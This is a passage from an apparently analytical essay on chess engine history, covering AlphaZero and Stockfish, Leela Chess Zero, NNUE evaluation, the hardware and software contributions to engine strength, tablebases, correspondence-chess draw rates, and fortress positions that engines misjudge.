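DeepMind tested AlphaZero against Stockfish 8, the 2016 engine champion, which used alpha-beta search and a hand-written evaluation function. After four hours of training, AlphaZero won the first match 64–36 without losing a game, according to Doggers in *AlphaZero Chess*. AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, according to the Chessgames.com page *AlphaZero*.

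Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to the conditions, which gave each side a fixed minute per move, in a statement Pineta reproduced in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. Stockfish's programmers had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical moments and spend extra time on them, and the fixed minute made this useless. According to chess24, critics also complained about too little memory for storing searched positions and an unusual number of processor cores.

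DeepMind answered most of this in 2018 with a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish. Each side had three hours plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish used its configuration from the engine championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. DeepMind (2018) also ran matches from common human openings, and AlphaZero won all of them. AlphaZero still won when Stockfish had an opening book, and Pete reports in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* that it also won a series of games at time odds.

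AlphaZero's 64% score in 2017 corresponds to an Elo lead of about 100 points, and its 57.5% score in 2018 to a lead of about 50. The critics may therefore have been right that the first match made AlphaZero look stronger than it was, though DeepMind had also updated the program between the matches. The hardware remained hard to compare because AlphaZero ran on chips built for neural networks, while Stockfish ran on ordinary processors.

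AlphaZero's 50-point lead did not last long. The Stockfish team rated version 11, which still had a hand-written evaluation function, 150 points above the version that had lost to AlphaZero. The games were more shocking than the margin, because AlphaZero won in ways that strong humans had once used against engines.

### A bishop shut in for 36 moves

In one published win, which Klein gives in full, AlphaZero had White. On move 12 Stockfish captured a pawn on c4. AlphaZero pushed its b-pawn to b4 instead of recapturing, and Stockfish protected its extra pawn by advancing its own b-pawn. After an exchange of knights on c5, three pairs of pawns blocked each other:

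| File | White pawn | Black pawn |
|---|---|---|
| b | b4 | b5 |
| c | c5 | c6 |
| e | e5 | e6 |

All three black pawns and Black's bishop on b7 stood on light squares. The bishop had returned to b7 on move 15 and did not move again until move 51. An ordinary material count valued it at three points throughout, but it took almost no part in the game.

AlphaZero then played on the other wing, where it had more pieces in action. It advanced its h-pawn and exchanged it to loosen the pawns around Stockfish's king. It won its pawn back on move 40, 55 plies after losing it. On move 46 it gave up another pawn, exchanged queens, and brought its rook to a7 to attack the bishop. Stockfish's rook had to guard the bishop, and AlphaZero captured the weak pawns and won on move 68.

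Kasparov had beaten Deep Blue in much the same way in the last game of their 1996 match, by shutting in a rook and a bishop. Stockfish 8 searched far deeper than Deep Blue, yet it got into the same kind of position and evaluated the position as slightly in its favor on move 22.

### Andrew Tang against an early Leela

Volunteers soon built Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design. In April 2018 it played an online match against the American grandmaster Andrew Tang, who is known for his very fast play. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero* reports that Tang scored 4 points out of 44, with one win and six draws. Leela ran on a single consumer graphics card.

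Tang lost all six of the slower games, which gave each side 5 or 15 minutes plus 2 seconds a move. In one, Leela gave up a knight for two pawns to expose his king. Lichess thought Tang could have survived with an advantage, but he had only 40 seconds left. Tang said he would not expect such a sacrifice from an engine. Bronstein had exploited engines that avoided giving up material, a weakness Leela did not show here.

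Tang drew three of the eight games played with one minute a side. All three involved fortresses and ended under the fifty-move rule, one on move 170. Nakamura's old method therefore still produced draws, at least against an early network in very fast games.

Tang won at a time control of 15 seconds a side. On move 16 Leela's queen captured on d4. Tang sacrificed a bishop on h7 with check, and after the king took it, Tang's queen took Leela's. The trick was three plies deep, as short as the blunders Kramnik and Kasparov had made against Fritz. Tang checkmated Leela 50 moves later with 1.4 seconds left.

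Leela had spent less than a tenth of a second on the capture. Its network gave that move a probability of 90% and the bishop check that refuted it only 10%. Monte Carlo tree search is slow to examine replies with a low probability, and here it had no time to do so. Lichess estimated that a quarter of a second would have been enough. An alpha-beta engine with a crude evaluation function would have found the tactic almost instantly. The neural network had therefore introduced a new weakness, since it could miss short tactics when the engine searched very little, but a human could exploit this only at speeds where humans also blunder constantly.

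### A network fast enough for alpha-beta search

Stockfish evaluated millions of positions a second, and a network like AlphaZero's would have been far too slow for that. Stockfish instead adopted the efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), which was developed for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. An NNUE is small and designed to reuse most of the calculation from one position to the next.

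The original version for chess, as Klein describes it, has one input for every combination of a king's square, another piece's type and owner, and that piece's square. "Own king on e1, own knight on b1" is one such input, set to 1 if true and 0 if false. There are 64 king squares, 10 kinds of other piece and 64 squares for each, so

64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 inputs

for one king, and the same number again for the other. At most 30 inputs in each half can be 1, because there are at most 30 pieces besides the kings.

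Each half feeds 256 numbers in the first layer. These go through two layers of 32 numbers, which produce a single score. If the program computed the first layer as in an ordinary network, that layer would need more than 10 million multiplications for each half, by far the most computation in the network. Since the inputs are only 0 or 1, the program can instead add up the 256 weights belonging to each piece on the board, which takes about 7,700 additions for a full set of pieces.

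Updating takes even less computation. If a knight moves from b1 to c3, one input in each half changes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The program subtracts the 256 weights for the knight on b1 and adds the 256 for the knight on c3, leaving the rest of the first layer unchanged. Only a king move forces a larger recalculation, because every input in that king's half depends on its square. These small updates suit alpha-beta search, which moves through the tree one move at a time.

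The rest of the engine works as before, with alpha-beta search comparing the network's scores instead of the hand-written ones. *Useful data*, a collection of the Stockfish team's measurements, reports that without the updating, a 2023 version of Stockfish slowed from 1.29 million positions a second to 0.70 million and lost about 68 Elo points.

The network is trained on a large set of positions with scores. An existing engine can produce these scores by searching each position deeply, and the small network then learns to predict the result without searching. Stockfish's developers later began using positions and scores from Leela's games against itself, so their small, fast network learned from the evaluations of a large, slow one that had learned from whole games.

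### Five engines on the same positions

Klein gave positions from AlphaZero's win to five engines, each for a few minutes on the same cheap desktop computer. Fritz 6, the oldest, used one processor core and very little memory. Positive scores favour AlphaZero:

| Engine | Evaluation | AlphaZero a pawn down | Later endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz 6 | hand-written | −0.66 | −0.66 |
| Stockfish 8 | hand-written | −0.12 | 0.00 |
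| Stockfish 11 | hand-written | −0.13 | +0.25 |
| Stockfish 12 | NNUE | 0.00 | +1.04 |
| Stockfish 14 | NNUE | 0.00 | +1.12 |

Stockfish 11 was about 135 points stronger than Stockfish 8 in *Useful data*, yet it scored the first position almost identically. Stockfish 12 evaluated White as having full compensation for the pawn, and it evaluated the endgame as very good for White. It searched about 4.6 million positions a second, against 7.5 million for both older versions, so more search can't explain the difference. Klein attributes most of it to the network.

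The network did not remove the horizon effect. On move 22 Stockfish 8 moved its rook to a8, which Stockfish 14 rated a blunder that raised White's advantage from about half a pawn to a full pawn. Stockfish 12 still selected the same move and evaluated the position as level. Its score rose to +0.91 only after Black's next move, while Stockfish 8's score still favored Black.

These few positions come from a game that Stockfish 8 lost, so they were likely to make it look bad. They can't show how often the newer versions are right where the older ones are wrong. But the shut-in bishop is the sort of long-term problem that anti-computer players had exploited since Levy. In these positions, changing the evaluation fixed the problem after three years of stronger releases had mostly failed to.

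### Stockfish from version 12 to version 19

The Stockfish team added NNUE in August 2020, and version 12 was the first release to include it. *Useful data* gives the results of a tournament between releases in which each side had five seconds plus 0.05 seconds per move. The ranges below come from three sets of opening positions.

| Release | Elo gain over the previous one |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 87–97 |
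| Stockfish 9 | 40–50 |
| Stockfish 10 | 56–64 |
| Stockfish 11 | 24–32 |
| Stockfish 12, first with NNUE | 174–217 |
| Stockfish 13 | 65–78 |
| Stockfish 14 | 67–77 |
| Stockfish 15 | 42–74 |

The network accounts for only part of the jump at version 12. Klein puts the gain from the NNUE code itself at 80 points, even though the slower evaluation almost halved the search depth. Another 20 points came from using the network only in quiet positions and the faster hand-written function in the rest.

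Later gains were smaller but steady. The Stockfish team announced gains of up to 50 points for Stockfish 16, up to 46 points over version 17 for Stockfish 18 in January 2026, and up to 44 points for Stockfish 19 later that year. Stockfish 18's network had new inputs that show which pieces are under attack, and it was trained on more than 100 billion positions scored by Leela. Changes to the search also improved the evaluation of fortresses. Stockfish 19's network added inputs for pairs of pawns, and its training set grew to hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a strong Leela network.

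In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) also replaced Leela's network with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It treats each of the 64 squares as a unit and adjusts how strongly squares influence each other according to the position, because distant squares matter less to each other when the pawns are locked. The new design added more than 100 points and brought Leela tournament victories over Stockfish.

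These gains can't simply be added up, because Stockfish's releases play mainly against each other, and small improvements raise ratings more against a near-copy than against a different engine. The Stockfish team's FAQ warns that ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare. None of the figures measures how well an engine plays against someone looking for its weaknesses.

### How much came from faster computers

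The largest estimate of hardware's contribution to playing strength comes from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They collected the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or about 73 per doubling, and computing power explained 88% of the variation in strength.

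This is a correlation over six decades in which software also improved. A program from 1997 ran on a faster machine than one from 1977, but it also used better search methods and contained more chess knowledge, so the method can easily attribute gains from software to hardware. The data also end a year before NNUE reached Stockfish.

Separating the effect of better software from that of faster hardware requires running engines on hardware from a different era. For *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) played 10,000 games between Stockfish 8 and slowed-down copies of itself, used older engines to calibrate the ratings, and worked out which real computers matched each speed. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's 1997 level at the speed of a 486, a home computer chip from 1994, so 2016 software would have made Deep Blue's 480 special chips unnecessary. Hippke estimated that better software was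 worth two to three orders of magnitude in computing power. Regan cites a similar result from 2014, in which an engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times faster.

Hippke's comparison measures average strength. He kept memory constant, which may be unrealistic for a 1994 machine, and the ratings come from games between engines. A Stockfish 8 slowed that much would search fewer plies ahead and still misjudge shut-in bishops, so Kasparov might have beaten it with methods that its rating does not reflect, though no one has tried this.

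A second experiment in Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good home processors became eight times faster over that period. An eightfold speed-up gained Stockfish 3 189 rating points, but it needed 32 times the computing power to match Stockfish 13. The gap between the two versions was 379 points in a rating list with many engines and 631 in Stockfish's tests against itself. Hippke concluded that hardware explained 30–50% of the progress and software 50–70%.

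Hippke's percentages may overstate hardware's share. If the two versions earned their ratings on equal computers, as they do in Stockfish's own tests, the 631-point gap is due to software alone. Adding the 189 points from hardware makes hardware's share 23%. Measured in doublings of speed, hardware supplied three (eight times the speed) and software five (32 times), which makes hardware's share 37%. By all of these measures, software contributed at least half. Hippke used only fast games of 30 seconds or less, so the split may differ in slower games.

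The value of doubling an engine's thinking time also depends on how much search it already has. In *Useful data*, Stockfish gained 218 points from eight times as much thinking time, again about 73 per doubling. A newer test suggests that the gain shrinks as games get longer. Stockfish 14 trailed Stockfish 17 by 165 points when both had 10 seconds a game (plus a small increment). Giving Stockfish 14 four times as much time cut the deficit by 124 points. With a base time of one minute, the same fourfold advantage cut it by only 76. At that time control, Stockfish 14 would have needed about 16 times as much time as Stockfish 17 to match it.

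Better evaluation accounted for only part of the software gain. *Useful data* reports that, to search 30 plies from the starting position, Stockfish 10 examined 135 million positions and Stockfish 17 only 6.3 million. The newer version examines fewer partly because it skips more, so its search is less complete at the same depth, but it still wins.

The split between computing power and software becomes unclear once training is counted. All these experiments measure only the computing power an engine uses during play and treat everything else as software, including a network trained using an enormous amount of earlier computation. By late April 2018 Leela had played more than 7.5 million games against itself on volunteers' computers, and Stockfish now trains on positions scored by Leela's successors. The NNUE design was clever, but without that data its network would have had much less to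 learn. The experiments therefore do not separate how much of the jump at Stockfish 12 and afterwards came from ideas and how much from computing power used in advance.

In 1990 Berliner and colleagues, whom Regan quotes, concluded from games between versions of the same program that small increases in depth could not make up for a large enough gap in knowledge. They expected that deeper search without more knowledge would not produce a world-championship player in the foreseeable future. Hsu's team, by contrast, predicted that searching 14 or 15 plies, with much longer extensions, would reach a rating of 3400. Deep Blue did not settle the dispute, because it had both deeper search and more knowledge. One of Klein's positions supports Berliner's conclusion about small increases in depth, since Stockfish 11 was still about as wrong there as Stockfish 8. But computing power did eventually supply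 the missing knowledge, when it was used to train neural networks.

### What endgame tablebases removed

An endgame tablebase stores the exact result of every position with a small number of pieces, so an engine using one doesn't have to judge those positions. Programmers calculate the results by working backwards from the final positions. Regan describes how one of the first, Ken Thompson's table for Belle, showed that in king and queen against king and rook, the rook could often move away from its king and hold out for up to 31 moves. Players had assumed that it had to stay close. In 1978 Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win against the table. Browne failed at his first attempt, and at his second he captured the rook on move 50, the last one the fifty-move rule allowed.

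Endgame tables for all positions with up to seven pieces now exist and take up about 140 terabytes. The longest forced win in them takes 545 moves, if the fifty-move rule is ignored. An engine with such a table makes no mistakes once the position is in it. The Stockfish team's *Syzygy tablebases* explains that the engine also uses the tables earlier, looking up positions during its search, so a line that exchanges down to a few pieces ends in an exact result instead of an estimate. This weakens the method Kramnik used in Bahrain, where he exchanged into pawn endings whose outcome Fritz could not calculate.

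Endgame tablebases always added only modestly to an engine's rating, and the networks have nearly eliminated that gain. Hippke estimated that seven-piece tables added about 50 points, but the Stockfish team measured far less in direct tests with six-piece tables. *Useful data* gives their results as 14 to 17 points for Stockfish 6 through 11, 7 points for Stockfish 12 and under 3 for Stockfish 15. Uski's *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test* quotes a 50,000-game test of Stockfish 17.1 in which the version with tables scored 50.2%, a lead within the margin of error. The engine now apparently plays most of these endings well enough without tables to get the right result against an equal opponent. The tables could still help against a player who deliberately aims for the endings it misplays.

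## Correspondence chess, where humans play with engines

Correspondence chess tests engines' weaknesses more directly than ratings do, because players can use engines to search for those weaknesses. Under the rules that the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF, 2026) put into force in January, players may consult any publicly available engine, book, game database or endgame tablebase. They must choose their own moves and, in individual events, may not discuss a game in progress with anyone. The standard time limit is 50 days for every ten moves, an average of five days a move.

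Any engine would have detected the short tactical blunders that Kramnik and Kasparov made against Fritz. A correspondence player can follow a slow plan like Levy's and use an engine to check every move for such mistakes. If engines still misevaluate some kinds of position, a player who knows which ones should be able to aim for them and beat opponents who simply follow their engines.

The opponent is also a human with an engine and may correct the engine's errors. The engines run for days instead of minutes. A win therefore points to an engine weakness that persists despite human correction and long analysis, but a draw doesn't show that the engine would have avoided losing on its own in a game lasting a few hours.

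Teams of humans and engines had already competed at faster speeds in "freestyle" tournaments, which allowed any combination of people and computers. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the best known of these with ordinary computers, in a field that included grandmasters with engines and engines playing alone. Their skill was in choosing which lines the programs should examine further. Such teams kept an advantage over engines alone for roughly a decade. The advantage had apparently disappeared by about 2017, when an engine playing alone won one of the last large events, but there were too few events to date the change precisely. Correspondence players had days per move instead of minutes, so they had more time to find something the engine had missed.

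### Two wins against engine advice

Jon Edwards, an American, won the 32nd world correspondence championship in October 2022. To win, he looked for moves that engines rejected or ranked low, then used the engines to test them, as he describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) and *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023).

After 20 moves, his game with Carlos Cruzado Duenas reached a position from a 2014 opening book, with material level. The book gave castling as the only continuation, and engines of the time also favoured it because it led to an ending with an extra pawn for White. Each side would have a queen and a bishop, but White's bishop moved on light squares and Black's on dark ones. White's bishop could never attack a dark square, so Black could blockade the pawns on dark squares, as in a fortress, and draw despite being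 a pawn down.

Edwards instead moved a rook to b5 and offered to exchange it. By move 32 the queens were off and material was equal, with a rook, a bishop and five pawns each, but no black pawn could stop White's pawn on b5 from advancing. White's king went from g2 across to a4, then back through the centre to h5, where it captured a pawn on move 66, 90 plies after the rook move. Black lost on move 77.

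The evaluation function had to score the ending with an extra pawn as a draw and the ending with equal material as a win. Kramnik had exploited the same difficulty in his pawn endings in Bahrain.

Edwards's 2017 game with Evgeny Lobanov, the reigning Russian correspondence champion, exposed a fault in how engines search. Edwards moved a bishop to d3 on move 12. Engines rejected this because Black appeared to win a knight seven plies later by trapping it on a4. But White can then sacrifice the bishop on h7. Black's king takes it, White gives check with the queen, and then White castles, despite being a bishop down with the knight still under attack. In Edwards's main line, White's attack becomes unstoppable 24 plies after the bishop's move to d3.

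Strong engines of 2017 could search well beyond 24 plies, but only along the lines they kept. Edwards reports that they kept rejecting the bishop move for days. When he entered the moves up to the sacrifice and started a search from there, the engine confirmed the win, but only at very high depth. He suspects that engines drop lines that look lost early in the analysis. This is plausible, and it would mean that the shortcuts that made engines stronger also made them miss this win.

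Edwards had an unusual advantage because he had written a book about bishop sacrifices on h7. Lobanov saw the danger only on move 14, gave up a knight for two pawns to avoid it, and lost on move 56. Edwards partly credits his better hardware. But if engines rejected the move even after days of searching, knowing where to look probably mattered more.

### A plan longer than fifty moves

Both of those wins came before neural networks changed how engines evaluate positions. Edwards's game with Sergey Osipov, from the world final that began in 2020, shows what he tried against newer engines. He chose an opening that would lead to a fixed pawn structure, in which he could rearrange his pieces for a long time without giving Black a forced route to equality. He wanted to make Black push pawns on the queenside until it was closed:

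| Black pawn move | What happened |
|---|---|
| a5 to a4 | Black played it on move 29 |
| b6 to b5 | Black played it on move 71 |
| b5 to b4 | Edwards thought he could force it, but not within fifty moves |
| b4 to b3 | the plan never got this far |

Once the pawn was on b3, Edwards intended to hide his king on the queenside, put both rooks on the g-file and break through there. He was sure this would win against any defence.

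Black's push to b5 took so long because White first had to bring several pieces to the right squares. By move 71 a knight on c3 and a bishop on d1 attacked the pawn on a4, and Black advanced the b-pawn to protect it. Neither side had captured anything or moved a pawn in the previous 37 moves. The advance restarted the fifty-move count, but Edwards believed forcing another pawn advance would take more than fifty moves, so Black could claim a draw first. He changed the pawn structure instead, and the game was drawn on move 119.

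ICCF exempts positions that a tablebase lists as won from the fifty-move rule, but only when seven or fewer pieces remain on the board, counting kings and pawns. The exemption did not apply to this position, which had 28 pieces.

Engines were little help in finding the plan. Edwards ran them for five days or more on every move, and more than a dozen moves still had the same score. His computers could examine nearly 100 million positions a second, so a five-day search would cover about 43 trillion. That is roughly 1,200 times as many as Deep Blue could examine in three minutes in 1997.

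The equal scores may still have been correct, since the position may have been a draw whichever of those moves White chose. Edwards believed he could force the pawn to b4, but this remains untested, and he thought Osipov's defence was as much human work as his own plan. The game shows that a person can find a purpose in a position where the engine's scores do not favour any one move. It is much weaker evidence that the engine was making mistakes, because Black never lost.

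### How the wins disappeared

The Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) publishes the number of wins and draws in every world final up to the 32nd. The percentages below are calculated from those counts because some of the CCLA's printed percentages are wrong. For the 31st final, for example, it prints 90.9%, but 121 draws in 136 games is 89.0%. The last row uses the official result.

| Final | Years | Games | Draws | Draw rate |
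|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 120 | 90 | 75.0% |
| 26th | 2010–2015 | 136 | 112 | 82.4% |
| 27th | 2011–2014 | 136 | 120 | 88.2% |
| 28th | 2013–2017 | 136 | 116 | 85.3% |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 136 | 123 | 90.4% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 127 | 93.4% |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | 136 | 121 | 89.0% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 136 | 126 | 92.6% |

In the fifth final, from 1965 to 1968, only 37% of the surviving games were draws. Hans Berliner, who later named the horizon effect, won it with 12 more wins than losses. The Russian grandmaster Aleksandr Dronov won the 29th final with just three wins and 13 draws, according to the crosstable in ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*.

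The lower draw rate in the 32nd final is misleading. Steffen Bock lost 13 of its 17 decisive games. He had the fourth-highest rating in the field, so it is hard to believe his opponents simply outplayed him that often. Of the 120 games he did not play in, 116 (96.7%) were drawn. Edwards and three others tied for first, each with two wins, including one against Bock, and Edwards took the title on a further tie-break. One of Edwards's wins came from a clerical error.

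The 33rd world championship final ended with 126 draws and ten wins, according to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025). All ten wins were awarded because Dronov died during the event and his unfinished games counted as losses. The ten opponents who were still playing him shared the world title, and the six who had already drawn with him finished half a point behind.

The next final began in December 2024 with 15 players, because ICCF couldn't find 17 who had qualified and wanted to play. According to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026), 54% of the games (about 57 of 105) had finished by August 2026, all as draws. The remaining games may end differently, since players can agree to a draw quickly but a win usually takes longer.

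Most of the decline in wins came before the neural networks that Edwards blames for it. The 27th and 28th finals had draw rates of 88% and 85%, and both ended before Leela's first public games in 2018. The 30th reached 93% and ended before Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020. Engines with hand-written evaluation functions, and careful human use of them, had already removed most winning chances, though neural networks may well have removed many of those that remained.

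### What the draws show

The draws are good evidence that chess is a draw with perfect play. If White could force a win from the starting position, better play should eventually have produced more White wins, but White won 18% of the games in the 25th final and only 4% in the 30th. This isn't proof, because some tablebase wins take hundreds of moves, and a forced win from the starting position could be far too long for any current engine to find.

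It is tempting to conclude that the players and their engines now make almost no errors. But a move can be an error by the engine's score and still not change the result. Suppose that every position scored between −1.5 and +1.5 is a draw with correct play, and that White starts at +0.3. Black then makes five slightly bad moves, each of which costs 0.2:

0.3 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.3

The position is still a draw. Two more such moves would take the score to 1.7, and Black would be lost.

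Real positions have no single boundary like this, but a player can be well behind and still draw. A king and knight, for example, can usually draw against a king and rook. An engine can therefore make small errors in every game and never lose. To beat it, an opponent must find positions in which those errors add up to a lost position before the engine recovers.

A draw can also hide a much larger error that neither side notices. If White had castled in the Cruzado Duenas game, as both the book and the engines recommended, the game would probably have ended in a draw. It would have looked well played, although by Edwards's analysis White would have missed a win.

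Draws are more likely when both players rely on the same engine, because if it overlooks a winning move, neither is likely to find it. An opponent using a different method might find the move. In *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) counted 55 draws in the first 55 finished games and joked that 17 versions of Stockfish were playing.

In some of the draws, the players did not seriously try to win. Two of the ten joint champions, Javier Ros Padilla and Angel Acevedo Villalba, drew their game in 15 moves after starting to repeat the position.

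If each game between these players had a 2.4% chance of producing a winner, a run of 126 draws would happen only about one time in 20, so the true chance was probably lower. The draws are weak evidence about whether the engines could be exploited, though, because the entrants in a world final, while excellent, are not the best possible opponents and mostly want to avoid losing.

### Attempts to produce a winner

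ICCF has since changed its rule on deaths. From January 2026, if a player in an individual event dies after making at least one move, adjudicators decide the unfinished games, unless the player had already lost a game on time in that event. Under the new rule, Dronov's opponents would not have won automatically.

The federation also offers organisers a tie-break based on predicting the opponent's moves. During an agreed part of the game, each player submits a move and a reply to the opponent's expected answer. If the opponent accepts that continuation, the player gains a prediction point. If the game is drawn, the player with more points wins the tie-break, and Black wins it if they are level. This separates players even when neither makes a losing mistake. A more direct proposal, a separate division without engines, did not win a majority in the Rules Committee, according to ICCF's *Report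 of the Rules Director*.

Another experiment changes how draws are scored. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, reports that about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments are now drawn, and describes a 78-game event to test a scoring system by Venceslav Rutar. A win scores 5–0. A draw scores 3–1 if one side finishes with more material and 2–2 if neither does. The system can reward players for an advantage too small to win with, although one reader objected that it might discourage sacrifices.

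ICCF players have also begun an event with preset, unbalanced openings like those in engine championships. In Uski's forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025), Harvey Williamson, one of the entrants, said he was pleased to be in a tournament where he expected 99% of the games not to be draws. He may be exaggerating, but wins should become much more common if the openings leave little margin for error, because mistakes that are harmless from the normal starting position would then be enough to lose.

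## Fortresses that engines misjudge

Any club player can often see that an engine has misjudged a fortress, because the engine scores one side as winning by several points while the other side draws by moving a king back and forth. Engine errors in correspondence chess can go unnoticed for a whole game.

Fortresses mislead engines for a different reason than the slow plans of Levy and Kasparov did. Those plans ended in a capture or breakthrough that a deep enough search would have found. A fortress leads to neither, so the engine's score stays high until its search reaches a repetition, the fifty-move limit or an endgame tablebase.

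### A bishop with nothing to attack

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, a study from Google DeepMind, include a fortress simple enough to work through completely. White has a king on b5 and a bishop on f7, and Black has a king on f8. Each side also has three pawns:

| File | White pawn | Black pawn | What guards the black pawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | e4 | e5 | the pawn on f6 |
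| f | f5 | f6 | the pawn on g7 |
| g | g6 | g7 | the king |

White is a bishop ahead, which is +3 on Shannon's scale. But the bishop moves only on light squares and all three black pawns stand on dark ones, so it can never attack them. None of the six pawns can move again, because each blocks the one facing it and the black pawns could capture only on dark squares, where the bishop can't go. White's king can't take the pawns on e5 and f6 because other pawns guard them, so its only possible target is g7.

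Black can simply move the king between f8 and e7. If White tries to drive it away from g7, play might continue like this:

| Move | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bishop to c4 | king to e7 |
| 2 | bishop to e2 | king to f8 |
| 3 | king to c6 | king to e7 |
| 4 | king to c7 | king to f8 |
| 5 | king to d7 | king to g8, the only legal move |
| 6 | king to e7 | king to h8, the only legal move |
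| 7 | king to f7 | no legal move |

On move 7, White's king attacks g7, but Black is not in check and has no legal move, so the game is drawn by stalemate. Moving the king to f8 or the bishop to c4 instead also gives stalemate, and after any other move Black's king returns to g8.

A 10-ply search finds that White can avoid stalemate and stay a bishop ahead, so it returns a score of about +3. A 50-ply search returns about the same score because it also stops short of the fifty-move draw, which is 100 plies away. Tablebases don't help because they cover at most seven pieces. This position has nine, and White can't force Black to give any up.

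Without the e- and f-pawns, the position would have only five pieces, and an engine with tablebases could look up the exact result. Rogozenco's *The fortress* presents this five-piece version as a basic pattern for players to learn, which holds as long as the defending king has reached one of the right squares. The four extra pawns make no difference to a person who knows the pattern. Zahavy and colleagues also tested a version in which White has nine light-squared bishops, a lead of 27 points. It is still a draw, because none of the bishops can attack a dark square.

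### Penrose's position

The best-known locked position is one that the physicist Roger Penrose proposed in 2017, hoping to learn what is special about human thinking. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns against White's four pawns, a lead of 29 points. But Black's king, queen and rooks are stuck behind the pawns on the a- and b-files and can't move. Only the bishops can, and all three are on dark squares. White's pawns all stand on light squares, so the bishops can't attack them, and they can't check White's king as long as it stays on light squares too.

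White has seven legal moves. Four are king moves to light squares, and all of them draw. The other three are pawn moves, two of which capture a rook, and all three lose because they let Black's pieces out.

Engines usually score the position as winning for Black. According to Business Standard, an engine playing White still finds the right moves and draws, even though it scores its own position as lost. It only has to score the rook captures lower than the king moves.

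Zahavy and colleagues changed the position slightly and checked the results on a web version of Stockfish, which was not running at full strength. Black's locked pieces stayed the same in these four versions:

| Black's pieces outside the locked area | Stockfish's verdict |
|---|---|
| one bishop | draw (correct) |
| two bishops | wrong |
| one bishop and three pawns | draw (correct) |
| one bishop and four pawns | wrong |

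One suggestion is that engines misjudge fortresses when the extra material exceeds a certain amount. That can't be the whole explanation, since two bishops are worth the same as one bishop and three pawns.

Treating every locked position as a draw would not solve the problem, because some can be won. In one variation, White can force checkmate in five moves by pushing a pawn, yet Stockfish scored it as winning for Black. In a variation of another Penrose position, White can win by walking the king around to capture two pawns, but Stockfish scored it as a draw.

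Nobody would reach these positions in a normal game, and the verdicts on them rest on human analysis. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) provides a firmer check. It uses an adapted version of Stockfish to prove that chess on a five-by-five board is a draw. Pawns in this game block or capture each other almost at once, and Stockfish scored some drawn positions as high as +6 for one side. Its hand-written evaluation function was designed for the full board, so the size of the error is weak evidence about current engines. But the result shows that large false scores also arise in lines that start from an ordinary opening position, at least on a small board.

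### Scores that stop rising

If a position is really winning, the score should rise as the engine searches deeper and finds more of the win, but in a fortress it should stay flat. *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) proposed using this difference to recognise fortresses with any ordinary engine.

Their main example comes from a game between Arshak Petrosian and László Hazai in 1970. Black was strategically lost and put his queen where White's knight could take it. Petrosian took it, and *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand* notes that engines are just as happy to do so. Play could then continue:

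1. White's knight takes the queen on b6, and Black's c-pawn takes the knight.
2. White pushes the h-pawn to h4, since otherwise Black closes the kingside by putting a pawn there. Black's g-pawn captures it.
3. White's queen goes to d2, and Black pushes the captured pawn's replacement on to h3.
4. White's g-pawn takes it, and Black's last h-pawn moves to h4.

Black's wall is now complete, and White's queen can't get through. Building the wall takes only eight plies, so the horizon effect can't explain why an engine misjudges the position. The search reaches the finished wall and scores it as a queen against a bishop. Rybka's score stayed between 6.74 and 6.80 at every depth from 2 to 20 plies.

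White could have won instead by moving the queen to d2 and the king to a4 via b3, then bringing the knight round to b3 to help win the pawn on a5. This plan takes eight white moves, so White gains nothing before ply 15, and then only a pawn. An engine that compares this with an immediate gain of six points takes Black's queen.

Guid and Bratko tested their method on 12 fortresses from a well-known endgame manual by Mark Dvoretsky, using Rybka and another leading engine, Houdini. In all 12, both engines' scores became practically constant beyond a certain depth, although Houdini's wavered slightly. Different moves also tended to get almost the same score, as expected when no move makes progress.

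They also illustrate a weakness in the method. In another position from the manual, the scores of the leading moves are just as flat, but White wins by sacrificing two of the last three pawns to open a path. Rybka did not recommend the first sacrifice even at 30 plies. When they made it calculate an exact score for every legal move, the sacrifice started with a low score but rose steadily and ranked first at 17 plies. So a flat score is a reason to examine the other moves, which takes much more time, but it doesn't prove a draw.

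The test also contained no comparable set of winning positions, so it can't show how often the method raises false alarms. Guid and Bratko recommended the method mainly for correspondence players, who have days to investigate each warning.

A flat score can harm an engine even without a fortress. In 2006 Rybka was the highest-rated program, but one version could fail to win with king and rook against a lone king, an ending beginners learn to win. If it searched at least 4 plies without reaching checkmate, it gave every winning position the same score, 4.92, so the scores gave it no basis for choosing between them. Searching 10 plies against perfect defence, it failed to win 19 of 100 games within the fifty-move limit. With a 2-ply search, the scores still differed, and it won every game.

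### Why engines had no fortress detector

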